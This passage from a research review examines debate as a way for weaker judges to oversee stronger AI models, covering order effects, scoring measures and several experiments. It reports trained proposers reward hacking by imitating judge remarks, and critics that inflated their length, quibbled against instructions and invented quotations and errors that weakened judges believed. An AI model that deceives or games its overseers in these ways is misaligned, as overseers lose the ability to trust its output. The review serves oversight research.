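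This resembles Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, in which experts may repeat the prevailing view if they hear it before giving their own. Xu and colleagues asked each model to answer on its own, but used those answers only to measure influence. An experimenter could start the debate by showing the agents all of these answers at once. If the first speaker's advantage then disappeared, the advantage would have come from reaching the others before they had committed to an answer.

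The order effect also seems to depend on whether the texts are fixed. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Qian Zhang and colleagues in which agents read several viewpoints that other agents had written independently, and the later viewpoints had more influence on the outcome. In Xu's own debates, where each agent responded to what came before, the earlier speaker had more influence. Neither experiment used a separate judge, so that can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that agents reading a finished set of views give more weight to the most recent one, while in a debate the opening speaker can also shape what everyone else writes.

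Order effects also vary by model. In Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold's debates, the opener's advantage was about twice as large with LLaMA as with Mistral. Experimenters cannot assume that people behave like AI judges either. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment showed little position bias, so a correction measured on GPT-3.5-Turbo would not have suited them.

### What swapping, randomising and simultaneous turns correct

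These remedies deal with different sources of an order effect. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally good debaters with equally good cases. The judge gives whichever text comes last a 60% chance of winning, and a debater who hears the opponent before responding gains another five percentage points. The table shows Alice's chances under different procedures.

| Procedure | Alice's chance in one debate | Alice's average over many debates |
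|---|---|---|
| Sequential, Alice always opens | 35% | 35% |
| Sequential, a coin toss decides who opens | 35% or 65% | 50% |
| Simultaneous, Alice's text always comes first | 40% | 40% |
| Simultaneous, a coin toss decides whose text comes first | 40% or 60% | 50% |
| Simultaneous, the judge reads both orders | 40% in one reading, 60% in the other | 50% |

Simultaneous turns remove the five-point advantage of hearing the opponent first, but the judge's position bias remains. A coin toss removes both advantages on average, which is enough for an experimenter who only wants to measure a judge's accuracy or find out which of two models argues better. A debater can still lose an individual debate because of the toss.

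Swapping the order treats the two sides equally within each debate but requires a second verdict. The two verdicts may disagree, which leaves the judge without a winner. If the two readings in the example are independent, Alice and Bob each win both readings 24% of the time, and the remaining 52% of debates end in a split. Calling a split a tie is fair to both sides, but it doesn't show what an unbiased judge would have decided. If a judge always chose the last text, swapping would balance its verdicts, but every debate would end in a split.

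Running a sequential debate twice, with each side opening once, also balances the two advantages. This requires a second debate as well as a second verdict, and chance differences between the debates can change the result. If Alice wins both times, speaking order alone can't explain her success. If each side wins once, the experimenter can't tell whether the judge's bias, the better-informed reply or the new wording caused the split.

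None of these remedies stops debaters from learning to save a misleading point for the end. A coin toss only gives both debaters an equal opportunity to do so. With simultaneous turns, both can do it in the final round, when neither can answer the other.

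## Does debate help a judge decide complex claims, with equal or unequal roles

A debate can be fair to both sides without helping the judge. She might do just as well answering the question alone or listening to a single adviser, so experimenters compare debate with both alternatives.

In consultancy, a single adviser defends either an answer assigned by the experimenter, which is wrong half the time, or the answer it thinks is right. In double consultancy, two advisers defend different answers without reading each other's arguments, so comparing it with debate shows how much the debaters' replies to each other add.

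How much debate appears to help a judge depends heavily on what it is compared with. It looks better next to an adviser who must defend a falsehood half the time than next to one who is free to tell the truth.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Judges tend to agree with a lone adviser, and it can be hard to see this from their accuracy alone. Suppose an adviser answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. A judge who accepts every answer is right 75% of the time. A judge who accepts 60 of the 75 right answers and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones is also right 75% of the time, but only the second judge shows any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

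| Measure | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who accepts 60 right and 10 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| False acceptances (share of wrong answers accepted) | 100% | 40% |
| False rejections (share of right answers rejected) | 0% | 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers she rejects. Macro-F1 averages an F1 score for accepting and one for rejecting. Each F1 score is 2c / (2c + m), where c is the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly and m is her total number of mistakes.

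Macro-F1 is also flawed, because a judge who guesses at random can change the score by accepting more or fewer answers. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts 50% of them at random scores 0.50, and one who accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. Balanced accuracy is 50% for both.

### Equal roles and a hidden text

In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debates between people than with a single adviser. The debaters could read a short story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Debate had not helped judges in earlier experiments of this kind, and Michael's team attributed the different result to longer, more flexible and more interactive debates. GPT-4 debaters did not produce the same benefit.

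In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small language model to debate copies of itself about such stories. The model earned more reward when the judge was more confident in its side. Nobody told it which answers were right, but the judge's accuracy still rose by four percentage points. Training a lone adviser to persuade the same judge did not clearly improve accuracy. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while the adviser quoted fewer and mostly repeated itself.

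The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the team had trained on human verdicts. Before that training, it agreed with the lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. In an earlier study, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge believed its adviser about 90% of the time. Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate when the judge trusts the adviser this much.

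Even with the better judge, most of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides. Accuracy was 68% with one adviser and 77% with debate. It was 72% when the judge assessed an adviser for each answer separately and the experimenters averaged the two assessments, and 75% when the judge read both advisers together. So seven of the nine percentage points gained did not require either side to answer the other. Debates with one turn, in which neither side could reply, were also as accurate as debates with two turns.

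When a story is hidden from the judge, debaters can help by showing her passages she has not read. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found less consistent benefits from debate on tasks where nothing was hidden. Later experiments therefore tested whether a critic could still help a judge who saw the whole problem.

### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether debate helps a judge decide complex claims, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics. The two texts describe one study and share their results on programming and logic, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

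A stronger model proposed an answer, and a copy of it read the answer and wrote whether it agreed. The two then wrote further speeches at the same time, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison with one adviser, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 score.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Answer and proposer's defence | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
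|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
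| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate was reliably better than one adviser in five of the eight rows: both logic pairings, the larger Qwen pairing on code and on mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. But with gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer. The proposer's defence had misled the judge, and the critic only corrected this. In the other four rows, debate improved on showing the judge the answer alone.

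A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 can reward a judge for guessing more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied with other measures, including balanced accuracy, which rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in the same five rows.

On code and logic, where debate helped, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy, and false rejections hardly changed. These figures seem to be shares of all verdicts, which makes the effect look smaller than it was. With the larger Qwen pairing on code, the proposer was right 73.7% of the time, and debate raised accuracy by 7.6 points and balanced accuracy by 14.3. Let a be the rise in the share of right answers accepted, and r the rise in the share of wrong answers rejected. Then:

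0.737a + 0.263r = 7.6 and (a + r)/2 = 14.3

The solution is a ≈ 0.2 and r ≈ 28.4, so the critic barely changed how the judge treated right answers but made it reject about 28 more of every 100 wrong ones. The same calculation gives about 27 for Gemini and 23 for Opus.

When the Opus judge would otherwise have seen only the answer, the first critique made it accept 33 more of every 100 right answers and about nine more of every 100 wrong ones. This judge had been rejecting too many solutions that it could not find itself, and a critic's agreement with the proposer made it more likely to accept them.

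The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. When the experimenters replaced the Qwen judge on code with a model as strong as the debaters, the advantage of debate over one adviser shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. Debate was no worse than before, but the stronger judge needed less help.

The judge also had to use the criticism. In the samples of correct verdicts that the team reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarize what each side had said. The three judges that benefited on code and logic nearly always did some checking. But the larger Qwen judge was right on 88% of the answers that the critic had assessed correctly and only 47% of those the critic had got wrong. Some of that drop must reflect harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues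 conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time.

The order of speaking could have contributed to this deference. The proposer had to answer first, and whenever the two wrote at the same time, the judge read the critic second. A judge that favours the last text would follow the critic more often, and so would do better whenever the critic was the better judge. The experimenters could have swapped the later speeches, but these made almost no difference, since the judges that benefited on code and logic gave the same verdict with or without them in 94% to 99% of cases. A better test would give the proposer a short final statement in half the debates.

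These results don't show that unequal roles are better than equal ones, because the team did not run debates that assigned the debaters opposite sides on the same problems. It dropped an early version in which both debaters proposed answers, because neither had a reason to engage with the other if the judge scored each answer separately.

### A critic who has to win

The critics in that study could not earn reward by misleading the judge, but the critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) could. The researchers trained one model to act as both proposer and critic on mathematics problems, and a weaker model gave eight verdicts on each answer. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted its answer. The critic's reward was the remaining share, so it gained from every rejection, even when the answer was correct.

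A proposer trained without a critic learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks imitating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held steady. The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. The steadiness matters more than the two-point gain in best accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

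But the critic could fool the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every debate. Limiting them to between 50 and 150 words solved this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Under one set of instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to quibble anyway because quibbling was rewarded.

The experimenters also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. The critic then began to invent quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply made the weakened judge more reliable, though it had not helped the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter most when critics have learned to deceive and the judge can't detect it. The study of untrained critics did not create these conditions.

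In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with fewer resources by generating many answers and critiques for 28 questions and selecting the ones the judge found most convincing. On programming problems, selecting the most convincing answers lowered accuracy if the judge saw no critique, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most convincing critiques made no clear difference, but a small effect would have been hard to detect with so few questions. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and logic problems and lowered it on formal proofs.

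### Judges who already have an opinion

A debate judge may already believe one side. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues measured those beliefs first. They wrote 100 pairs of opposed statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s had held back an existing market for supersonic flight or had only supported exploratory research. Someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would probably choose the second statement, which is false. About half the participants held the correct general belief on their topic and half the mistaken one.

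Each participant chose one of two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). With a single adviser, who was assigned one of the two statements, accuracy went from 51.3% (41 of 80) to 48.8% (39 of 80).

The debate group's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the group started lower, at 41% correct. It would have reached about 50% if people had replaced their answers with coin tosses. Its final 57.6% is not clearly better than that, since 92 coin tosses would land at least as far from an even split about one time in six. It is also not clearly better than the adviser group's 48.8%. Some of the gain may therefore come from people doubting a wrong answer rather than recognizing the right one.

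Combining judges' verdicts seemed to help. When the researchers pooled individual verdicts into majority votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

The effect of debate varied among the AI judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the larger models already knew the answers, so a debate had more chances to mislead them than to teach them. Although debate seemed to hurt Sonnet, the model still scored well above the human judges.

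To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some AI judges to hold a false general view. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Sonnet's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers also told these judges to change their minds if they heard strong reasons, so the results may partly show how each model handles conflicting instructions rather than how it revises a belief.

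### Advisers who may change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with disagreement resolution, in which two models try to settle their dispute before a judge decides. They gave pairs of models expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two was right. In debate, each model had to keep defending its first answer. In disagreement resolution, which lasted at most five turns, each model looked for the point their disagreement depended on and could then adopt the other's answer. Two weak models served as judges.

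| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| First answer of the better adviser, with no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate's large improvement over the judge alone comes mostly from narrowing the choice to two answers. Debate did no better than a judge choosing between those two at random, who would be right half the time. Disagreement resolution did best on average, though with GPT-4o and Claude the judges did slightly better when the advisers had not spoken to each other.

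The judge did very little to resolve disagreements. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The score therefore mainly measures how often the advisers persuaded each other of the right answer. Always following the better adviser would have been slightly more accurate, but the judge would have needed to know which one was better. It could learn this by testing both on questions with known answers.

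Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason in good faith. If one adviser persuades the other of a falsehood, the judge hears a unanimous recommendation. In a debate, she would still hear the objection, but she would need to be skilled enough to use it. When Jiang's team tried stronger judges, debate did better by about three points.

### Whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie

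Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This could be true because the honest side has better evidence, or because a reply can expose the dishonest side. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, letting the two sides answer each other raised the judge's accuracy by only two percentage points, so refutation can explain only a small part of the truth's advantage in the experiment's stories.

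The training experiments suggest something similar. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed some proposers to give wrong answers, but during training the models came to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, presumably because that was the easier way to win. At first this happened even without a critic to refute wrong answers, but the models trained without one later learned to fool the judge.

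Critics can lie too. If the proposer is right, the critic's objection is the false claim, and the proposer has to refute it, which is impossible when the critic speaks last. The invented quotations that convinced the weakened judge were lies of this kind. A critic that is free to agree, as in the study by Elasky and colleagues, avoids this problem as long as it isn't rewarded for objecting. But because such a critic doesn't have to defend false objections, the study hardly tests the claim about lying.

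Another experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested more directly whether knowing the truth is enough. They trained a critic on fixed solutions, using the answer key. The critic learned to assess solutions accurately when rewarded for saying whether they were right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect the judge's verdicts were too hard to change, or too erratic, for the critic to learn from.

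The claim seems to fail outright on the hardest questions. Jiang and colleagues took one of their three question sets from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many fields. The judges chose the right answer in only 33% to 44% of these debates, less often than a coin toss would. Both debaters were defending an answer they had reached on their own, so neither was exactly lying. But the judges could not tell a good refutation from a bad one, which would also have helped a deliberate liar.

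Carro and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence against the claim. They had panels of AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. In panels of three copies of one model, judges alone in holding the right view gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges alone in holding the wrong view gave it up 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. The judges were giving way to a majority, and the experimenters had planted their beliefs, so the result is weak evidence about debaters who stand to lose by conceding.

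Letting the judge check some of what the debaters say is not a reliable remedy, because a few checks can mislead her. In a debate printed by Arnesen and colleagues, one side argued that a family in a story was travelling to colonize new planets, and the other that it was travelling to make money. Both quoted real lines from the story. A judge who confirmed either quotation would not have learned whether it supported the conclusion.

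Suppose an honest debater makes ten true statements, and a dishonest one makes eight true statements and two false ones. The judge does not know which is which, checks one of the first speaker's statements at random, and finds it true. The chance that this speaker is honest rises only from 50% to 56%. If she takes this result as proof of honesty, she will be wrong 44% of the time, and she might have done better by weighing the arguments. A dishonest debater who expects a check can also add true but irrelevant statements to make a false one harder to find.

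Checks can also hurt the honest side. If the builder says the surveyor found the attic sound and dry, but the surveyor reported only that it was sound, a judge who asks whether the report confirms the builder's statement will be told it does not. She may then doubt him about whether the attic is sound, which was the only point that mattered.

Checking a single statement is more useful when the opponent chooses which one, as in the formal protocols for AI debate, provided the opponent can find a false statement that matters to the argument.
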